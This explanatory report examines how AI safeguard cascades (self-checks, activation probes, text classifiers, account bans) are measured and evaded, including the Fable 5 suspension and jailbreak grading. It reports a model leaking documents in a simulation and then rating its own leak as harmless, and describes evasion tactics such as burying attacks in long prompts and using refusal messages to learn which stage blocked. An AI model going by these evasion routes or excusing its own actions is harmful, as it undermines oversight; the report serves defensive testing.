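*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on two effects related to models' leniency toward their own text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced this preference to familiarity, as models favour text they find easy to predict. Tsui and colleagues (2025) found that models corrected errors in text from elsewhere but failed to correct identical errors in their own.

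Khullar and colleagues examined whether a model also judges the same action differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. They tested ten models on code and the use of tools such as email. The models rated their own work in the same response, in the next turn, or in a new conversation that presented it as material to review.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them, and researchers ran tests to see which patches worked. The probability that a randomly chosen working patch was rated higher than a failing one was 0.99 when the model gave its ratings in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. The models mainly overrated their bad patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

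Other experiments tested judgments about safety. In one, models were five times as likely to approve a patch written under the influence of malicious instructions when they judged it as their own earlier work. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. More time to reason did not consistently improve the judgments.

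Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference when the patch appeared in a new conversation. In the coding tests, the effect also largely disappeared when the work came from another model. An operator that tests a self-check on other models' answers can therefore miss the problem and set a threshold too lenient for the generator's own answers.

Checking an answer with a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the processing the generator has already done. A new conversation has to process the text again, which adds about 89% to the compute for an average exchange if the checker is as large as the generator. If the new conversation includes the prompt, anything misleading in it can still affect the checker. Showing the checker only the answer avoids this and cuts the added compute to about 3%, but could let coded answers through.

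Checking within the same response may still be better than not checking. In *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*, Huang and Nonato de Paula (2025) instructed seven small models to draft an answer, score its harmfulness and refuse if the score was above zero. On one set of attacks, the share blocked rose from 14% to 94% for Mistral, but only from 12% to 37% for Falcon. The researchers tested no harmless requests, so some of the improvement may have come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

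### Recognising harm after writing it

Several results show that a model can fail to refuse even when it is able to recognise the harm, so a fresh copy of it can still be a useful checker. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, for example, flagged nearly all of the harmful answers that Phute and colleagues had induced them to write.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that researchers had altered to comply with harmful requests. Models altered with a method based on reinforcement learning reliably complied, but they still rated the requests as harmful and worth refusing about as strongly as the original models did. Models fine-tuned on examples largely lost this judgment. An operator that lets customers fine-tune the generator should therefore build the checker from weights the customers can't change.

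*ShallowDefend* (2026) compared a model's own decisions about whether requests were safe with outside judges' verdicts on its final replies. The model agreed with each judge about as well as the judges agreed with one another, which was only moderately. This agreement doesn't show that the model's decisions were right, because the model and the judges may share errors.

Judging an answer can be easier than deciding whether to refuse a request, because the checker can read the answer, which may spell out the dangerous steps. The generator has to decide before the answer exists, often from an ambiguous request. It also has to be helpful, follow the user's instructions and continue smoothly from what it has already written, whereas the checker only has to answer one question.

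Measurements inside models support this explanation. *HARC* (2026) found that a model's activations represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can detect that a request is harmful without starting to refuse. Some attacks suppressed one or both signals while the model processed the prompt. With two of the three attacks compared, both signals returned strongly once the model began to answer, but too late to change the response. A separate checker can still act on evidence that appears this late because it doesn't have to continue the answer.

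None of this helps with errors caused by missing knowledge. If the generator writes an unfamiliar but dangerous procedure without recognising the danger, a fresh copy of the same model will probably miss it too, and a smaller checker is even less likely to recognise it.

### Another kind of evidence

A checker can also differ from the generator in what it examines or how it reaches a verdict. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared four language models and a set of 174 written rules as checkers of actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The rules match patterns in the text of an action. Each checker judged 560 actions that should have been blocked, and the judge based on Claude Opus failed to stop 61. The table shows how the other checkers did on those 61, counting a referral to a human as a miss.

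| Second checker | Missed among all 560 | Missed among the 61 that Claude Opus missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku | 14% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 44% |
| Written rules | 14% | 11% |

Haiku and the rules had almost the same miss rate when tested alone, but Haiku repeated 35 of Opus's misses and the rules repeated only seven. GPT-5.5 repeated fewer of Opus's misses than Haiku, mainly because it missed fewer actions overall. Haiku and GPT-5.5 each had a miss rate more than four times as high on the actions Opus had missed as on the full set.

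GPT-5.5's miss rate fell sharply, to 1.4%, when referrals to a human counted as catches, because it had referred 47 of the 560 actions. Whether referrals should count depends on whether the operator has people available to review them.

Yang also added rules for cloud services, which cut the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed. An operator who tested only the rules would have seen an improvement, even though the whole system was no safer.

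The written rules had been tuned or patched using most of the test cases. On a separate set of cases, about subjects the rules didn't cover well, they missed 53% of the actions that should have been blocked. Seven shared misses are too few to establish independence, and Yang claims only to have detected no correlation. Rules suit tool calls, which have a fairly fixed form, better than answers in ordinary language, where the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

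Changing the type of model may do little to reduce shared errors if both models read the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with general language models at scoring work against written criteria, a task unrelated to safety. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds in a cascade brought only small gains.

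An activation probe does not read the text directly. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by the scores from a probe and from each of two text classifiers, then compared the rankings. The two classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to that of the larger classifier, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

They then averaged the scores of different pairs, again holding the refusal rate on ordinary conversations fixed. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers took more computation but helped only modestly. Weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked nearly as well as the best weighting.

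The combination's success is stronger evidence that the checkers make different errors than the rankings are, because two checkers can rank exchanges differently and still miss the same attacks. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the test data, which probably makes all the pairs look slightly better than they are. Both text classifiers were built from Anthropic's own models and trained on the same examples, so they were probably unusually similar. But the probe was trained on examples of the same kind, so its different errors probably come from what it reads or its much simpler design.

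The probe still isn't independent of the generator, because it reads the generator's activations. If a prompt changes those activations so that a dangerous request resembles a harmless one, it can mislead both the probe and the generator. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw this with a simple probe on the middle layer of Vicuna-7B. It blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 100 that an automated search had reworded to make the model comply. A separate guard model that read the text blocked 96% of them. On Llama 2, a similar probe blocked 49%.

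That probe read one layer and judged only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer and keeps scoring as the answer is generated. If signs of harm return during the answer, as *HARC* found for some attacks, Anthropic's probe may still detect them. An operator can't count on this for every attack, so a probe needs to be paired with a classifier that reads the text and has separate weights. In Anthropic's cascade, however, the text classifier only receives exchanges that the probe escalates. To measure how often both miss the same harmful exchanges, the operator also has to run the classifier on a sample of those the probe has cleared.

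## Preparing for attackers who adapt

An operator can measure how often each stage misses and how often the stages miss together, but only on the examples in the test. The people who wrote those examples usually had not seen the finished defence. An attacker sees how the system responds and chooses the next prompt accordingly. The prompts that a checker misses may therefore be far more common in an attack than in the test set.

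The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 2.4% of attacks based on known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of attacks that another model had newly written. Most of this gap seems to come from the attacks being new, not from the attacker learning from failure. In an earlier, more elaborate version, the attacking model found out whether each attempt had worked and then tried again, but it did not do significantly better than with a single attempt. A more skilled attacker might gain more from feedback, and the researchers concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

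### The spammer's best reply

Spam filters ran into this problem two decades earlier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the filter and the spammer as two players in a game, each with its own costs and rewards. The filter loses a little when it lets spam through and much more when it blocks a real email. The spammer gains when a message gets through but pays for every change made to disguise it, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. If W is the cost of the cheapest disguise that works and ΔU is what the spammer gains by getting through, the spammer alters the message only when

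W < ΔU.

In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one for each word altered, so it could alter about 20 words per message before the losses cancelled the gain. The test set held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

| Situation | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, spammer does nothing | 94 of 481 | 2 |
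| Ordinary filter, spammer adapts | 481 of 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the spammer | 93 of 481 | 0 |

The filter's miss rate rose from 20% to 100% although nobody had changed the filter. If an operator had published the 20% rate, which was correct for the test set, it would have been far too low for the next day's mail.

The third filter recovers by calculating the spammer's best reply in advance. When it receives a message, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one. It therefore treats an innocent-looking message as suspicious if a disguised advertisement would look the same. This filter even blocked fewer legitimate emails, because a spammer who always disguises spam no longer sends the undisguised kind that some legitimate emails resemble.

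This recovery depends on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows exactly how the ordinary filter works. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer replace words with synonyms instead, the anticipating filter missed 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary one. They also ran the game for many rounds, and with one kind of disguise the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The filter treated the words that the spammer favoured in one round as suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter soon treated them as innocent again.

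Real attackers rarely know exactly how a filter works, but they can experiment. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge of the filter, and gave efficient methods for learning enough about simple filters to get past them. How much an attacker can learn depends on how many tries the operator allows and how much each one reveals.

### Sixty-nine tries

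Suppose a cascade stops 99% of an attacker's attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the cascade, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at about 300. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% raises the number needed for a 50% chance to 693, which would be tedious by hand but could be automated.

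Attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same prompt again will often get the same verdict, so an attacker who repeats prompts does worse than the formula predicts, while one who learns from failures does better. If every failure raised the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 29 attempts instead of 69.

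The operator can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts that collect too many flags. The table assumes that every failed attempt raises a flag and that false alarms are independent. It also includes the biologist from earlier sections, who sends 20 requests a day, 4% of which are wrongly flagged.

| Account closed at | Attacker's chance of success per account | Accounts needed for even odds | Biologists banned within a month |
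|---|---|---|---|
| 3 flags a month | 3% | 23 | Nearly all |
| 10 flags a month | 10% | 7 | About 96% |
| 30 flags a month | 26% | 3 | About 0.1% |

A user outside these professions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the account in a month, even under the strictest rule. The harm from false alarms falls almost entirely on the biologists. The attacker needs only 23 accounts, so the strict rule achieves little where a new account takes a minute to open, but much more where opening one requires a verified identity or a payment card that the operator hasn't seen before.

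A waiting period is gentler. If users must wait ten minutes after each flag, 69 attempts on one account take eleven and a half hours, while the biologist loses about eight minutes a day. An attacker with many accounts can make attempts in parallel, so a waiting period works best with some check on who opens accounts.

Published enforcement figures give some idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, not only jailbreaks. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, about 3%.

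The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, a poor estimate of the error rate because about 96% of banned users never appealed. If their bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would be mistaken. That is probably far too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent users surely switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

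Operators can also review conversations after the fact. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying. Following a short added instruction, Claude gives the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Like any follow-up in the same conversation, this takes little extra compute. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

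A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but it can be low enough for judging accounts because an attacker's repeated attempts add up as evidence. An attacker who needs 69 conversations to succeed would collect about 54 flags at the 78% rate, while an ordinary user would average fewer than one over the same number of conversations. The review can miss the successful attempt, which is likely to be the best disguised, as long as it catches the earlier failures.

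Those percentages call for some caution. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not with verified harm. Claude also judges its own answer in the conversation that produced it, and other researchers found that models are too lenient with themselves in that setting. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

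By reviewing conversations later, the operator can close an attacker's account before the attacker gets the next answer, and can collect examples for training the checkers that work in real time. Later review can't take back an answer that the attacker has already read. Innocent users also lose some privacy, since the operator has to keep their conversations and sometimes has people read them.

### What a refusal gives away

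According to the news site 150sec, early spammers had no reliable signal of which tactics were working. An attacker using a chat product can learn within seconds whether a prompt worked by seeing whether the system answers or refuses. A fallback that the system announces to the user is as informative as a refusal.

A refusal that names the stage that blocked the request gives away much more than a generic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request has to pass three stages, and that the attacker has ten ideas for getting past each, of which one works. With a generic refusal, the attacker may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If the refusal names the stage, the attacker can solve the stages one at a time, in at most 30 tries.

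Besides the wording of the error message, operators need to check for answers that stop halfway and bills that include output, because both show attackers that the prompt got through. An operator that streams text can't hide this completely.

Vague messages also make things harder for legitimate users. A toxicologist who knows that a biology rule caused the block can rephrase the question, apply for verified access or report a mistake, and a developer needs to know which requests failed and why. A sensible compromise is to name the subject of the policy but not the stage that applied it. Anthropic's API comes close to this by usually returning a category such as biology or cybersecurity. Hiding the intervention would reveal the least to attackers, but Anthropic soon dropped its one hidden safeguard on Fable 5 because users protested.

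### Beatable is not the same as cheap to beat

Researchers have defeated many published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. Theorists have also shown that, under certain conditions, no efficient filter can be perfect.

Neither result shows that a defence fails to make attacks harder. A proof that some harmful input will get through doesn't establish how much time, money or skill an attacker would need to find it. Researchers who break a published defence are usually experts, and nobody closes their accounts after repeated failures. The results also don't show that a given defence makes attacks hard enough, so that has to be measured.

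Suppose a new account costs an attacker $20 and lasts for ten attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first success takes 100 attempts on average and costs about $200 in accounts. If the chance is 0.01%, it costs about $20,000. A government would still spend that much to beat the second system, but most people would not.

Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards on this reasoning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

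In one of Anthropic's tests, according to SC Media, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could go back and retry whenever the system blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. If every turn had been an independent attempt, the attacker would have needed about 5,000 turns for a 50% chance of success against Fable 5 and about 330 against Opus 4.8. The real turns built on one another, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the safeguards made the attacker's work many times longer. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

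Skilled people can find jailbreaks quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and in longer agent tasks within days, although at the end of June Anthropic still counted no universal jailbreak of that model. Once somebody publishes a working technique, other attackers can use it with almost no effort. Operators therefore have to fix known weaknesses quickly, even those that were hard to find.

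Disguising a request to get it past the checker may also lower the quality of the answer, because the disguise can make the generator's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that had worked against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. They applied each attack to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and compared Claude Opus 4's accuracy with and without it.

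| | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | 100% |
| First attack | 32.3% | 15% |
| Second attack | 49% | 49% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed most of the model's accuracy above that level, and the second removed about half. These losses compound in a long procedure. If a task had five steps and the model got each one right as often as it answered these questions correctly, it would get all five right 22% of the time without an attack, 2.8% with the second attack and 0.4% with the first. An expert could spot and fix some of the errors, but a novice, who needs the help most, could not.

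An operator shouldn't rely on this loss of capability. The two attacks reduced the model's capability by very different amounts, so Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less. The comparison also shows why counting bypasses is not enough, since an attacker gains nothing from an evasion that leaves a frontier model no more useful than one anybody can download.

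### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a commercial model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over how serious one safeguard bypass was. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report reached the US government, which on 12 June applied export controls barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the government's action as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

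Anthropic complained in its statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on this standard would halt new releases across the industry. According to CNAS, however, the administration regarded the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access.

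Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing from Fable 5 that they could not already get elsewhere. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more with other users or on other software. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

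The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. With a miss rate just under 1%, an attacker who keeps trying could expect the old technique to work occasionally. Anthropic had already said that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help. The more serious limitation is that the 99% figure is for a technique known when Anthropic trained the classifier, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block the next one.

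The repair caused more false alarms for users on coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, so the cost rule would justify almost none of those extra false alarms. The repair makes more sense as a condition for bringing the model back online.

### Grading a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of the bypass. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks for cyberattacks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade starts from four scores, and CNAS's own proposal partly matches them.

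| Anthropic's criterion | Low score | High score | Closest criterion from CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster | Unlocks |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | None |
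| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret | Already public | Diffusion |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum grade. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is graded informational, however broad or easy it is.

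The first two criteria separate minor jailbreaks from universal ones. A minor jailbreak only gets requests past the classifier that Anthropic was blocking as a safety margin, so the answers give an attacker little or nothing. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so it takes far fewer attempts per answer. If each jailbreak takes about 100 attempts to find, an attacker who wants eight dangerous answers needs about 800 attempts with narrow jailbreaks but only about 100 with a universal one. Anthropic classed the jailbreak that Amazon reported as minor.

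A jailbreak's grade can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before its disclosure would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. The grade of a secret technique rises once somebody posts it online.

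Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak that gets the top score of 4 for capability gain and zero on the other three criteria has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, though the first might help an expert do something catastrophic. Assessors can raise the grade in such cases, so grading the most important ones depends on their judgment.

CNAS adds a criterion that Anthropic's draft lacks, called depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, for a conversation or throughout a long task by an agent. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to assess jailbreaks by reproducing each attack and testing it on models from across the industry. Anthropic's draft lets developers grade jailbreaks of their own products. In June the two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain, and a common scale would have settled that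 only if both had tested the same technique on the same models.

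## Testing a cascade before and after launch

No single test covers everything an operator needs to know about a cascade. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that did not rule out the narrow one that Amazon's researchers found within days of the launch. The table lists the usual tests in order.

| Step | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Errors on known kinds of exchange | Error rates on live traffic, or on new attacks |
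| Shadow deployment | Flag rate, escalation rate and delay on real traffic | Misses, and how users and attackers react to a refusal |
| Human red-teaming | The effort that people like the testers need to get through | The chance that a real attacker succeeds |
| Staged release | Complaints, retries, and whether a flag really stops the answer | Rare misses |
| Continued sampling | Changes in traffic, and misses that score near the threshold | Most misses that the checker scores as clearly harmless |

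### How large the test sets have to be

An operator needs three test sets: ordinary exchanges, harmless exchanges that resemble attacks, and harmful exchanges. It should report the results for each set separately, because an average over all three depends mostly on how many exchanges of each kind the operator collected.

If a checker flags none of n harmless exchanges, its false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n, or 0.05% for 6,000 exchanges. A checker with a rate of 3/n would have only a 5% chance of flagging none, so the operator can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence.

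Measuring a rate takes many more exchanges than bounding it. To estimate a rate f to within a fraction r of its value, also with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − f) / (f × r²).

Estimating a flag rate of 0.05% with a margin of error of a fifth of that rate takes about 190,000 exchanges, which would produce about 96 flags. The relative precision depends mainly on the number of flags, so higher rates need fewer exchanges.

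| What the operator wants to establish | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| The false-alarm rate is below 0.05% | 6,000 harmless, with no flags |
| A false-alarm rate of 0.05%, to within a fifth | 190,000 harmless |
| A false-alarm rate of 4% on borderline exchanges, to within a fifth | 2,300 borderline |
| Recall is above 99% | 300 harmful, with no misses |
| A recall of 95%, to within two percentage points | 460 harmful |

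Published tests are often much smaller. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and tested it on synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If the total was close to 300, these figures imply that only about 80 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could have been nearly 4%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but 80 prompts are far too few to establish that.

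The mix of test cases matters as well as the number. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-based guard on 29 cases, many of them written to evade it. Its recall was 68.8%, and 73.3% of its flags were correct, which implies that it caught 11 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 13 clean drafts. The paper presents these figures as a description of how the guard fails, not how often it would fail on real traffic, and other developers should interpret results from their own hard cases the same way.

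The formulas also assume that the exchanges are independent. Kramár and colleagues made 17,108 test prompts by applying a list of known jailbreak techniques to one set of harmful requests. A checker that fails on one technique may fail on hundreds of these prompts at once, so the test is much less informative than one with the same number of independent prompts. Some of their other test sets are small. The 11.5% false-alarm rate for longer harmless security conversations is consistent with 7 flags in 61 conversations, in which case the true rate could be between about 5% and 22%.

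### Attacks buried in very long prompts

A test set reveals failures only under the conditions it includes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks surrounded by large amounts of software code. The harmless prompts they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe design | Misses on short attacks | Misses on attacks in very long prompts | False alarms on harmless very long prompts |
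|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens, one variant | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

The linear probe failed because it averages token scores across the whole prompt. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 6 and each harmless token scores −2. The request alone averages 6, but with 900,000 harmless tokens around it, the average is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 of a harmless prompt.

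The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens, so padding can't dilute the score. But taking a maximum can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more ten-token stretches that might score high. The last design in the table missed none of the long attacks but flagged four-fifths of the harmless long prompts. An operator who tested only short attacks would have seen miss rates between 9% and 14% for all five designs and had no warning of either dilution or false alarms.

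Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The miss rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. If so, the selected probe's 3.0% is seven misses, and its true rate could be between about 1% and 6%. That range is narrow enough to show that the redesign worked, but not to rank the better designs.

Operators should vary the length, language, number of turns and subject of their test exchanges. Setting thresholds on one kind of traffic and testing on another also helps. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and used only coding prompts for the corresponding test.

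### Running the cascade without acting on it

A shadow deployment runs the cascade on real traffic without blocking any answers. It shows how often the cascade would flag an answer and how much work would reach the second checker, before any user gets a wrongful refusal. A service with 10 million exchanges a day handles 190,000 in under half an hour, but the operator should still run the test for weeks, because the mix of users changes with the hour and the season. False alarms also cluster, and if they arrive in groups of five, the operator needs about five times as many exchanges for the same precision.

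*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker meant to catch text fabricated by an AI agent, partly by looking for repeated sentences. On its first day in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. With enforcement on, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without a flag. Their offline test had found no false alarms, but it included only four harmless cases, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

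The flag rate alone doesn't show how many flags are wrong, so someone has to read the flagged exchanges. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) similarly treats disagreements between a shadow checker and the existing one as cases to examine, since the existing checker may be the one that is wrong. The example service produces 5,095 flags a day, of which 95 are correct, so reviewers who read 500 flags would find about nine real attacks. That sample would show that most flags are wrong, but the estimate of attacks caught per day would still range from about 40 to 170.

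### Paying people to break it

Red-teamers look for misses directly. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to their first bounty, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions. They were offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, with more money for answering more questions. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what an unguarded model would give.

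The choice of questions affects the result. The hardest of the ten questions was jailbroken in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. The domain matters even more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the UK AI Security Institute's red team said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

Grading can also mislead. The best reports in the bounty mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that earned points for their length. The amount of effort testers spent is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and calibrated the estimate using testers' own reports.

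The 3/n rule also applies to a search that finds nothing. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production cascade without finding a universal jailbreak. At 95% confidence, this rules out a rate higher than about one per 580 hours of similar effort, an amount of time a well-funded team could easily spend.

A larger group of testers may also find jailbreaks that a bounty missed. In February 2025, after the first bounty ended without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels. According to The Decoder, one participant passed all eight within six days, using more than one technique. By then, participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages.

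### Thirteen, two, five and one

Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming to compare four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The intervals in the table are rough 95% limits, calculated by treating each discovery as an independent event.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
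|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| An activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap, which doesn't prove that the designs are equally good. But comparing the first and last directly doesn't show a convincing difference either. If they were equally vulnerable, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, and it may be, but one vulnerability is very little evidence.

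The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is better. The three designs that use them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. Chance alone would produce a gap that large favouring exchange classifiers only about 4% or 5% of the time. If the measured rates are right, testers would need about eight million queries on each system to confirm that the production cascade is better than the two-stage version before it. At the pace of the production campaign, that would take roughly 70,000 hours per system.

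The intervals also don't account for differences between the campaigns. The four systems guarded three generators. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-equipped testers should have found more weaknesses, so the results may understate the newer designs' relative strength, but the new questions could have been easier or harder to extract answers to.

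The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier, because Cunningham and colleagues left out users with a refusal rate of 5% or less. They did this to exclude people who weren't red-teaming, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker whom the classifier rarely caught. They also report that the production system had the longest time to first discovery, at 30 hours. That system had only one discovery, and the fastest of 13 discoveries on another system will tend to be quicker even if that system is no weaker.

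No jailbreak from the bounty got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper gives no corresponding expert result for the production version, so that version's clean record may reflect who tested it.

### Three starting points for one improvement

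The production cascade refused 0.050% of traffic, up from 0.036% for the two-stage version before it. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic announced was relative to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had published a year earlier.

Those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. It is based on about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could be from 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.050% is the flag rate from the shadow deployment, for a classifier that also covered biological and nuclear weapons.

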